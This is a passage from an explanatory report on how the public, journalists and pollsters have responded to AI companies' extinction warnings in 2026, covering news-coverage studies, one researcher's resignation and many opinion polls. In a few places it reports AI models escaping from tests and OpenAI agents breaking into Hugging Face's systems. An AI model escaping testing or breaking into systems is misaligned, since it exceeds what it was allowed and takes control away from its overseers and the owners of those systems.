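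An outside verifier needs both access and permission to disclose what it finds. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a US government centre test their models before release. A later government framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Secret tests may well make models safer, but they give the public no reason to trust the companies more. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators could do more for public trust because they could find out when a training run began. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have admitted evaluators but don't show them everything an employee would see, partly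 to protect trade secrets.

The weakest part of a company's commitment is usually the penalty for breaking it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A violation can cost up to $1 million, while Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares. A lawsuit could cost much more, and Amodei argues that obeying new safety laws should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause.

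In a prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed training a new model for more than a month, and listed this among the risks to its business. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay as news, but Tech Trenches found it in the prospectus. Securities law gives this statement more weight than Anthropic's others, because a false statement in a prospectus could have put the company in court, and not just embarrassed Amodei as one in an essay would have. For that reason even Tech Trenches, which is scornful about the essay, believes that Anthropic did delay something.

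## How journalists report the warnings

Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from the news, because few people read safety frameworks or share prospectuses. Researchers have counted articles on a large scale and found little support for some critics' complaint that journalists frighten people with science fiction, or for the opposite complaint that they reprint whatever AI companies tell them.

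### How often extinction appears

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or danger from AI and to summarise each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries into categories by hand, and the model sorted the rest. The category "existential risks" included extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI that works against human interests.

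| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk came up in about 1,180 articles, just under 3% of those the team collected. Privacy and discrimination each came up nearly twice as often. This counts against the simplest form of the distraction argument, since talk of extinction didn't stop journalists from writing about present harms. But a count of articles gives a paragraph in a local paper the same weight as a front page, and it doesn't show how many people read either. The sample also leaves out many articles behind paywalls and ends almost two years before the warnings of September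 2026.

The model made many mistakes in sorting, but its total for a category may still be roughly right. Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that the human coders had found. In some of those categories, only about 65% of the cases it flagged were correct. Suppose existential risk was one of them and the model flagged 100 cases. About 65 would be correct, and if those were 70% of the real cases, the true number would be about 93. The 35 or so wrongly flagged cases would nearly offset the 28 or so that the model missed.

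Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its economic and environmental effects. Both papers use the same news database over the same period, so the second offers little independent confirmation of the first.

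### Gloomy about everything

How frightening an article about AI is may depend more on the newspaper than on AI itself. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of the North American articles were much more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

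But North American articles that weren't mainly about AI were even more negative, at about 41%. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. That adjustment probably goes too far, because stories with cautionary morals are usually negative, so removing the negativity also removes some of the caution. The comparison with other news is more convincing. Piper and Pearman didn't count mentions of extinction, but their results suggest that American readers shouldn't infer much about how dangerous AI is from the tone of the coverage.

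Newspapers also covered worry about losing control of AI long before company leaders signed warnings. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Fast and Horvitz's study of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found that this concern had grown, along with hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare.

### Who gets quoted

Companies are the usual source for AI news. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had graduate students code 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company or business, 134 cited an expert or researcher from outside business, and only 8 cited an activist.

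The tone of the articles varied greatly with the sources they cited. Of the 52 articles that cited only sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% focused mainly on benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that cited no such sources. Some of this difference must come from the choice of subject, since a report on a product launch will quote the manufacturer, while a report on a scandal may be unable to.

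These articles predate ChatGPT, and only a few of them mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The results may not apply to extinction warnings, where the company's representative brings the bad news. A reporter who distrusts company sources for being too cheerful might even find a gloomy one more honest. Stories that included former employees were darker in 2022 as well. Of the 32 articles in which they appeared, 56% focused mainly on downsides.

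Researchers disagree about how uncritical the coverage is. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from earlier research that industry sources tend to lead coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 found the reporting more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. Vicsek and colleagues also found more disappointment with AI than hype. Journalists can evidently quote companies most of the time and still doubt them.

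### What a quotation leaves out

A news report usually has room for only a speaker's conclusion and perhaps one reason. Even speakers with hours to talk often leave part of their argument unsaid. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the premises behind each, from interviews in the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. In 76% of cases, at least one premise was missing and had to be inferred.

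Two language models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, did the extraction separately. A third, from OpenAI, compared their answers with the source and decided on a final version. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions in pairs to find premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if resolving the others would not remove it.

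Yann LeCun is optimistic about persuasive AI because he expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and he thinks the assistant will work like a spam filter. Roman Yampolskiy compares making AI permanently safe to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. The models' analysis lists seven disagreements between the two men, four of which would disappear if they agreed on whether new abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

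Across all the arguments about existential risk, present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the root disagreements, while causal claims made up 29% and 40%. Value judgments made up 17% of the premises and 11% of the root disagreements, so the two sides weren't mainly arguing about what matters. In the debate about AI and human relationships, by contrast, the guests often disagreed about whether comfort from a machine counts as companionship.

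The comparison produced 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions about existential risk, all drawn from the same 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The pattern held after Koçak and colleagues accounted for this repetition in their statistics. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the models can extract an argument, but weaker evidence that they can identify the disagreement at its root.

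If this is right, a journalist who can ask only one follow-up question should probably ask what the speaker expects to happen and why people couldn't recover from it, because "It could kill us all" is only the conclusion.

### Four reports of one resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and many newsrooms covered it at the same time, so their reports are easy to compare. Readers of such a story need to know what the speaker stands to gain, what any quoted probability refers to, whether an informed person disagrees, and how the statement compares with the company's record.

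Four reports from the next couple of days illustrate how much of this reached readers. Axios published an explainer on how AI might kill everyone, and Mint published an article about Coxon's shares. NDTV ran *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, and Yeni Şafak ran *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Four articles are far too few to represent the coverage as a whole.

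| Report | Speaker's financial interest | Meaning of the probability | Informed dissenter | Company's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Pressure from investors, but no speaker's own stake | Explains p(doom), but not what each person meant by it | LeCun, in one line | No |
| Mint | The Anthropic shares Coxon gave up, but not the OpenAI shares he kept | No probability quoted | No | A recent safety promise and the escapes from testing, briefly |
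| NDTV | Both sets of shares | No probability quoted | No | Only Anthropic's reputation |
| Yeni Şafak | No | No probability quoted | No | No |

The reports covered money best, partly because Coxon had raised the subject himself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". NDTV, retelling that interview, wrote that he didn't want to make Anthropic more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building. NDTV's version makes him sound more admirable but omits the reason to believe him, which was that he had nothing to gain.

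None of the four articles mentioned that in February Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause, although Coxon was accusing the company of racing. Mint came closest to checking the record. It quoted Anthropic's statement that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed", and also described cases in which both companies' models had escaped from tests or broken into real systems, but left readers to decide whether the steps were adequate.

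Dissent was scarcer. Axios reported that one expert, LeCun, disagreed, but didn't give his reasons. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* included a second expert, Samuel Marks, but he works at Anthropic too and supported Coxon. His agreement helps confirm what people at the company believe, but it doesn't give readers the view of someone who thinks they are wrong.

The four articles also left out the week's clearest number, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* included the estimate and also reported that both Hubinger and Coxon said current models pose no threat of extinction. Their statement about current models belongs near the top of any such story, because a reader who sees only "could kill us all" may reasonably wonder whether to stop using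 a chatbot.

All of this is hard to do in practice. Coxon posted his thread on a Tuesday, and editors wanted the story by Wednesday. A report as short as Yeni Şafak's could not have covered everything, but it could have included a sentence about the shares.

### The best-informed source is an interested one

Only people inside the companies have seen the unreleased models and heard how colleagues talk about them, but they usually hold shares, want more resources for their team, or have a reputation to protect. An outside academic is more independent but may know only the models that the public can use. Someone who has just resigned has inside knowledge and may be more independent than current staff, but can still have a financial stake in the company, as Coxon did in OpenAI.

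Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This would be important news if true, but it is hard for a reporter to check. An executive's denial wouldn't be evidence against the claim, because Coxon says executives hide their fear from the press. A reporter would need more people who had heard the private conversations, or documents from the time.

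Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues say. In a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima, he describes how people in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", which other employees could confirm or deny. He is also well placed to explain how pretraining works. But three years in a laboratory that hasn't built a superintelligence don't settle whether one would kill everyone. A news report that calls him an "insider" throughout gives all three claims the same authority.

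### How suspicious to be

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues for much more suspicion in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He compares AI companies to the cigarette manufacturers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his account, AI companies achieve something similar by flooding the public with possible future risks, and journalists who write up each new warning help them do it.

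One weakness of the comparison is that the cigarette companies were trying to keep people from believing that their product was deadly. If a tobacco executive had announced in 1953 that cigarettes might kill everyone, the announcement would have deserved front-page coverage. Kayser-Bril's complaint is stronger if it is about unsupported claims. A company's claim that its new model is dangerously powerful makes a poor story until someone outside the company has tested the model.

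Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* calls the panic about AI much more extreme than the backlash against social media, which its writer had studied earlier. Fear attracts readers, so a journalist and a company can both gain from an alarming story even if neither deceives the other.

Treating every warning as publicity would also be a mistake. Reporters would have dismissed Coxon, who gave up shares to speak out, just as they would a chief executive about to launch a product. They could also skip checking whether a particular warning was true. Experts can debate a danger that turns out not to exist, so CJR, the journalism review, was wrong to argue in 2023 that AI would seem to be an existential question simply because experts were debating whether it was one. But a serious dispute among experts about whether a product could kill everyone is news, whichever side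 is right.

Repeated warnings make it harder for editors to decide how much space to give each one. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman pointed out in CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's revelations were not new and that Anthropic began when worried employees left OpenAI. Fortune (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading labs since 2023. An editor could sensibly give the fifth warning less space than the first, unless it came with new evidence. In this case some of the evidence was new, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

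In a post quoted by the Reuters Institute, Timnit Gebru complained that news organisations hype AI in every boom without looking up what they wrote decades ago. The same habit lets failed warnings go unnoticed. According to International Business Times Australia, Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. The warning is vague, but it includes a date, so reporters can ask him about it afterward.

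## Opinion polls on the danger and on trust in developers

Between 13 and 27 September 2026, while Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown were still in the news, at least five pollsters asked Americans about AI. Most respondents were worried, and most didn't trust the AI companies. The exact figures are harder to interpret, because the share of Americans who seem to fear extinction can more than double depending on how the question is worded.

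### How many people think AI could end humanity

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September. In it, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which adds up to the 73% in the headline. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

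The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In June, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters, and 27% considered extinction from AI likely. In October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the pollster Ipsos gave people a list of possible consequences of AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

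| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | AI's growth leads to human extinction | High risk | 33% |
| The Argument, June 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Likely | 27% |

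The margin of error in the *Politico* poll was about 2 points, so chance can't explain a range from 27% to 73%. Most of the gap comes from how mild an answer the pollster counts. If we count only the strong answers, 38% were very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain in the *Politico* poll, and 33% called it high in the ABC poll. So roughly a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and about another third agree with a milder version of it. A headline saying that three quarters of Americans fear extinction is accurate about Quinnipiac's question, but it makes the second group sound as worried as the first.

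Polls about concern also don't measure how likely people think extinction is. A 2% chance of everyone dying would be enough to worry many people. The polling company YouGov has used the same question since 2023, asking how concerned people are, "if at all", that AI will end the human race. In an online discussion titled *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a commenter who considers YouGov reputable argued that this wording probably biases the results. The phrase "if at all" lets people say they aren't concerned, but asking how concerned they are still suggests that there is something to be concerned about.

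Two other YouGov results make it hard to take the percentages literally. In June 2025, 43% were concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. In March 2026, YouGov asked the same about "a technology", without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. The second question covers AI as well as other technologies, such as nuclear weapons, so concern should have been at least as high. AI researchers made a similar mistake when they rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI for any reason.

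Android Central (2025) described a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. More than half also thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity one day, so at least 11% of respondents thought both were likely. The two beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, because people could use an AI less intelligent than they are to do something terrible. But those respondents may also have been agreeing with each statement as it came, which is a common problem in surveys.

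Many Americans seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in its own September poll, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about its misuse. We therefore can't assume that all of the 73% who were concerned about human survival accept the argument about a superintelligence that resists correction, and some of them have presumably never heard it.

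### What people mention without a prompt

People mostly talk about something other than extinction when they choose the subject themselves. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, although more than four times as many thought it likely to cause extinction. Voters may rank issues by what they think a politician could fix this year, or by what they have to pay for, rather than by how many lives are at stake.

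Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters. Asked how AI could help or harm them, 34% cited job losses and 32% cited misinformation. The consultancy's summary of voters' concerns also includes water and electricity costs, but not extinction. The question's wording probably contributed to this, since people asked about harm to "you" are likely to think of their job or electricity bill before human extinction.

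More people cite extinction when a pollster lists it as a risk, but it still ranked last among the risks reported from the October ABC poll. In that poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% for economic inequality. In 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

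Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, is an example of how the two kinds of worry fit together. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, and said that people relate to it and that there wasn't really anything he could do to control where AI ends up. Someone like him could truthfully say he is concerned about human survival, leave AI off a list of his top two issues, and put his job first if asked what worries him.

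Prompted questions are better for finding out whether people would accept a rule against dangerous AI, while open ones are better for predicting whether they would vote for a candidate because of the issue. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. Another commenter in the same online discussion cited a survey in which over half of young people thought it had doomed humanity, and noted that this had produced no huge surge in support for European green parties.

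In answers to the open-ended questions, the public's order of worries is quite close to that of AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern in the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. If talk of extinction had driven out concern about present harms, as the distraction argument claims, we would expect people to mention extinction more often than they do, and jobs and false information less often.

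### Why some people aren't worried

The most direct evidence about the doubters' reasons comes from June 2023, when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, had them explain why in their own words, and sorted the explanations. Among the people who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems should come first, followed by the belief that AI wouldn't cause extinction. This evidence is now old. People answered within days of the statement's publication, when many were hearing the idea for the first time, and before AI agents had broken into anybody's systems.

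Another reason, more recent polling suggests, is that many people don't expect AI to become much more capable than it is now. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how AI compares with professionals at various tasks, and how it will compare in ten years.

| Ability | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
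| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

The two columns are similar, and apart from driving, the respondents as a group expected AI's abilities to barely change in a decade. In effect, they think AGI is far off, though they have probably never argued about its definition. This is also the expectation that recent evidence contradicts most clearly, since METR found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every few months. About a fifth of the respondents weren't sure about most of these abilities, so the figures don't all represent firm opinions. But someone who thinks AI will be no better at science in 2036 than it is today has no particular reason to worry about superintelligence.

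The polls mostly suggest that people who know more about AI worry about it more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, conducted in March 2026, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. MarketingProfs reports a similar pattern for extinction in a YouGov survey from late 2024, in which 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Field found that, among AI experts, the least worried were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

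People rate their own knowledge in these polls, and some may have learned what they know from alarming videos. Using AI also seems to be associated with a different attitude than knowing about it. YouGov (2025) found in June 2025 that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one, compared with 26% and 47% of all Americans. Perhaps using a helpful chatbot makes people less afraid of AI, or perhaps frightened people don't use it.

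### A danger that liberals increasingly see

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about this in 2023, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Other polls also found that Democrats see more risk than Republicans, though the size of the gap varies with the question. In the October ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. *Politico* found that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI in general very serious.

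Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax probably doesn't explain this, because he posted it on 14 September, only a day before YouGov published its comparison. His general enthusiasm for AI may have contributed over a longer period. Who delivers the warning may also matter. In August, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that citing the warnings of Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

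The division is only partial. Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, which puts them at odds with the president they voted for.

### Trust in the people who run the companies

Quinnipiac also asked how much trust people had in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said "a lot" and 21% "some", while 29% said "not so much" and 45% "none at all". This split of 24% to 74% is more lopsided than the one on the danger. The answers are also more intense, since "none at all" was the most common.

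*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports on a Reuters and Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. This is a judgment about safety, so someone could share it while believing that every executive is honest. It could reflect doubt about the companies' competence, the first of the qualities that Mayer and colleagues described, as easily as doubt about the other two.

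The public has a fairly low but mixed opinion of AI companies' good will. CBS News (2026) reported in May that big majorities thought the companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain more power for themselves and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine and to make people's tasks simpler. Many respondents must have chosen both selfish and helpful motives, which seems a reasonable view of a business.

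Public distrust of AI companies predates most of their broken promises. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, had YouGov survey 1,001 American voters, and 82% didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. OpenAI had not yet disbanded its Superalignment team, and Anthropic had not yet made its promise to pause. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Vox that people had learned from a decade of crises caused by technology, and Vox gave social media as the main example. So the companies may have started with little trust because of what other companies had done, and their own record evidently hasn't increased it.

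Distrust extends beyond AI companies to the government. In the Veleonis survey, 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. CBS found that two thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, in which 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Low trust in the companies is less damning when people also distrust the government.

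### Which leaders and which alternatives

Polls about individual leaders give contradictory rankings. In August 2026 CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted particular leaders to act responsibly on AI. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that about 76% distrusted Amodei, compared with around 70% for Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Satya Nadella did best, with 65% distrusting him. In this poll Amodei, who warns most insistently, did worse than Huang, who thinks the warnings are overdone.

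The Veleonis survey of voters, taken three months earlier, has nearly the opposite order. Each executive's net score is the share who view him positively minus the share who view him negatively. Nadella was at −3, Amodei at −33, Altman at −51 and Zuckerberg at −66.

The age of the respondents may explain some of this, but the format of the questions probably explains more. In the CNBC poll, 35% trusted Nadella and 65% didn't, so nobody appears to have been counted as undecided. Someone who has never heard of Amodei is unlikely to say they trust him, and so is counted as distrusting him. In a net score, people with no opinion count on neither side and pull the result towards zero. A little-known executive therefore looks worse in a poll like CNBC's than in one that reports a net score. Neither poll can show whether giving warnings makes a leader more or less trusted.

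The options offered have a similar effect when pollsters ask who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 28% of voters chose the tech industry, more than chose state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). This result may overstate trust in the industry, because the published options didn't include independent experts. When the CNBC poll offered young people an independent expert body, 36% chose it, just behind the 40% who wanted the federal government to set the rules.

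Anthropic ran a much larger survey, of 51,993 Americans, and found that 15% trusted AI companies to make the decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts. A company would normally be wary of publishing such a result about its own industry, which is a reason to believe it. But the result also supports what Anthropic was already asking for, since outside evaluators are central to Amodei's plan. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, but that precision doesn't help if the sample was unrepresentative or the answer options steered people. The 15% is therefore best compared with the 28% support for the industry in Fox's poll, which asked a different question with different options.

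In the Veleonis survey, people were asked which of eight big technology and AI companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, and 59% chose none or weren't sure. Google led with 10%. More voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably than unfavourably, by 20 points on average. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were viewed unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, so developing AI isn't enough to make a company unpopular. People may like these two companies because they have used their products, such as maps and spreadsheets, for years.

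### Believing the speaker without trusting him

The *Politico* poll is unusual because it also included a question on whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. About half of Americans thought they do, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, intended to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

Only a minority of the public shares the view, common among commentators, that the warnings are advertising. Twice as many people think the leaders are sincere. But the question offered only one selfish motive, so someone who suspects that the companies want rules to shut out their rivals would have had to choose "marketing" or give no answer.

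The Quinnipiac and *Politico* polls suggest that roughly a quarter of Americans or more think AI leaders mean what they say about the danger but still don't trust them. If the two polls had surveyed the same people, and half thought the leaders sincere while 74% had little or no trust in them, at least 24% must have held both views, because the two figures add up to 124%. This is only a rough minimum, since the polls used different samples, and one question was about leaders who give warnings while the other was about AI leaders in general.

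The signatories of the pause letter took much the same position in 2023. AI leaders could reasonably complain that people trust them less for being honest about the risk, while a company that kept quiet might avoid the question. Experiments could test whether this happens.

### Slower, but how much slower

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, though the size of the majority again depends on the answers each poll offered. In the Associated Press poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Reuters and Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to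 slow down.

*Politico*'s respondents were less decisive. While 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. The question combines two opinions, so neither answer fits, for example, a cancer patient who thinks AI is nowhere near good enough yet but still wants a pause.

Some of these questions also leave out the drawbacks of caution. About eight in ten people in the Associated Press poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but nearly everyone would prefer that if it had no drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards is more useful because it included a drawback. Even if the standards slowed down AI development, 86% supported them and 9% didn't.

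Groups that trust companies more seem less eager to slow them down. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than any other political group does. In the Associated Press poll, only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three quarters of Democrats. The pattern also holds for people under 30. Only 20% of them trusted businesses' use of AI, and they were more worried about the speed of development than people over 60.

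This makes sense if people see a slowdown as a substitute for trust, since someone who expects a developer to stop before things get dangerous sees no need for a law to make it stop. But the same pattern would appear if enthusiasm for AI made people both trust the companies and oppose delay. Women and younger voters in the Fox poll were an exception to the pattern. They were more likely than others to favour a slower pace, yet they were also the ones who preferred to let the tech industry monitor its own creations. They may have chosen the industry because they disliked the other options, which were all politicians.

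### Have the warnings hurt AI's reputation?

Jensen Huang and the computer scientist Andrew Ng both say that talk of doom has damaged AI's public standing. Altman and some of the others they criticise partly agree. In an NBC News survey reported in Blaze Media's *AI’s PR is in the toilet*, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

September 2026 was close to a natural test of their claim. The warnings were unusually loud, and in the Reuters and Ipsos poll 69% of people said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If such warnings quickly turn people against AI, answers to the same question should have been noticeably more negative afterwards.

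There are two good comparisons. Reuters and Ipsos found that 36% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in August and 39% in September, the highest share since they began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March and 53% in late September. That fall is also within the margin of error, and the theory predicts a rise.

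The September warnings didn't produce a large, immediate drop in AI's reputation. They might have had an effect too small for polls of this size to detect, or one that takes longer to appear. They might also have mattered less because most people already knew that AI leaders give such warnings.

Public opinion of AI had worsened before September. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who said AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup asked a similar question about society in general and published its results on 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned. In Gallup's poll, the share who said AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

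(Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 53% look inconsistent, but Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. The ABC poll reported no such middle group, and 57% called AI bad for society.)

Long series of comparable polls are rare, as Our World in Data points out, but a few can help test whether earlier warnings caused the earlier decline. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The one big jump came in the year of the pause letter and the CAIS statement, which supports Huang and Ng. But 2023 was also the year when ChatGPT reached a mass audience and teachers, illustrators and office workers began to see what it could do, so either explanation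 fits the jump. The share has not risen since then, which is harder to reconcile with the view that each new warning adds to the damage.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is closer to the subject of the warnings. In 2023 it put the question to 20,810 adults, of whom 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) has 43% for that November. The later figures can be set beside its question about whether AI's effects on society will be negative:

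| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI to have negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |

Fear of extinction fell by about 10 points between 2023 and the end of 2024, although AI leaders kept talking about it. It then recovered within a few months. Over the same period, the general view of AI worsened by 13 points, while fear of extinction grew by 7. By spring 2026, 46% expected negative effects on society, about the same as the previous June.

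Between March and June 2025, the shares of people who were very concerned about misleading fake videos, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. The share who were very concerned about extinction rose by 6. A campaign of extinction warnings should mainly increase the fear of extinction, so these similar increases look more like a general rise in negative feeling about AI.

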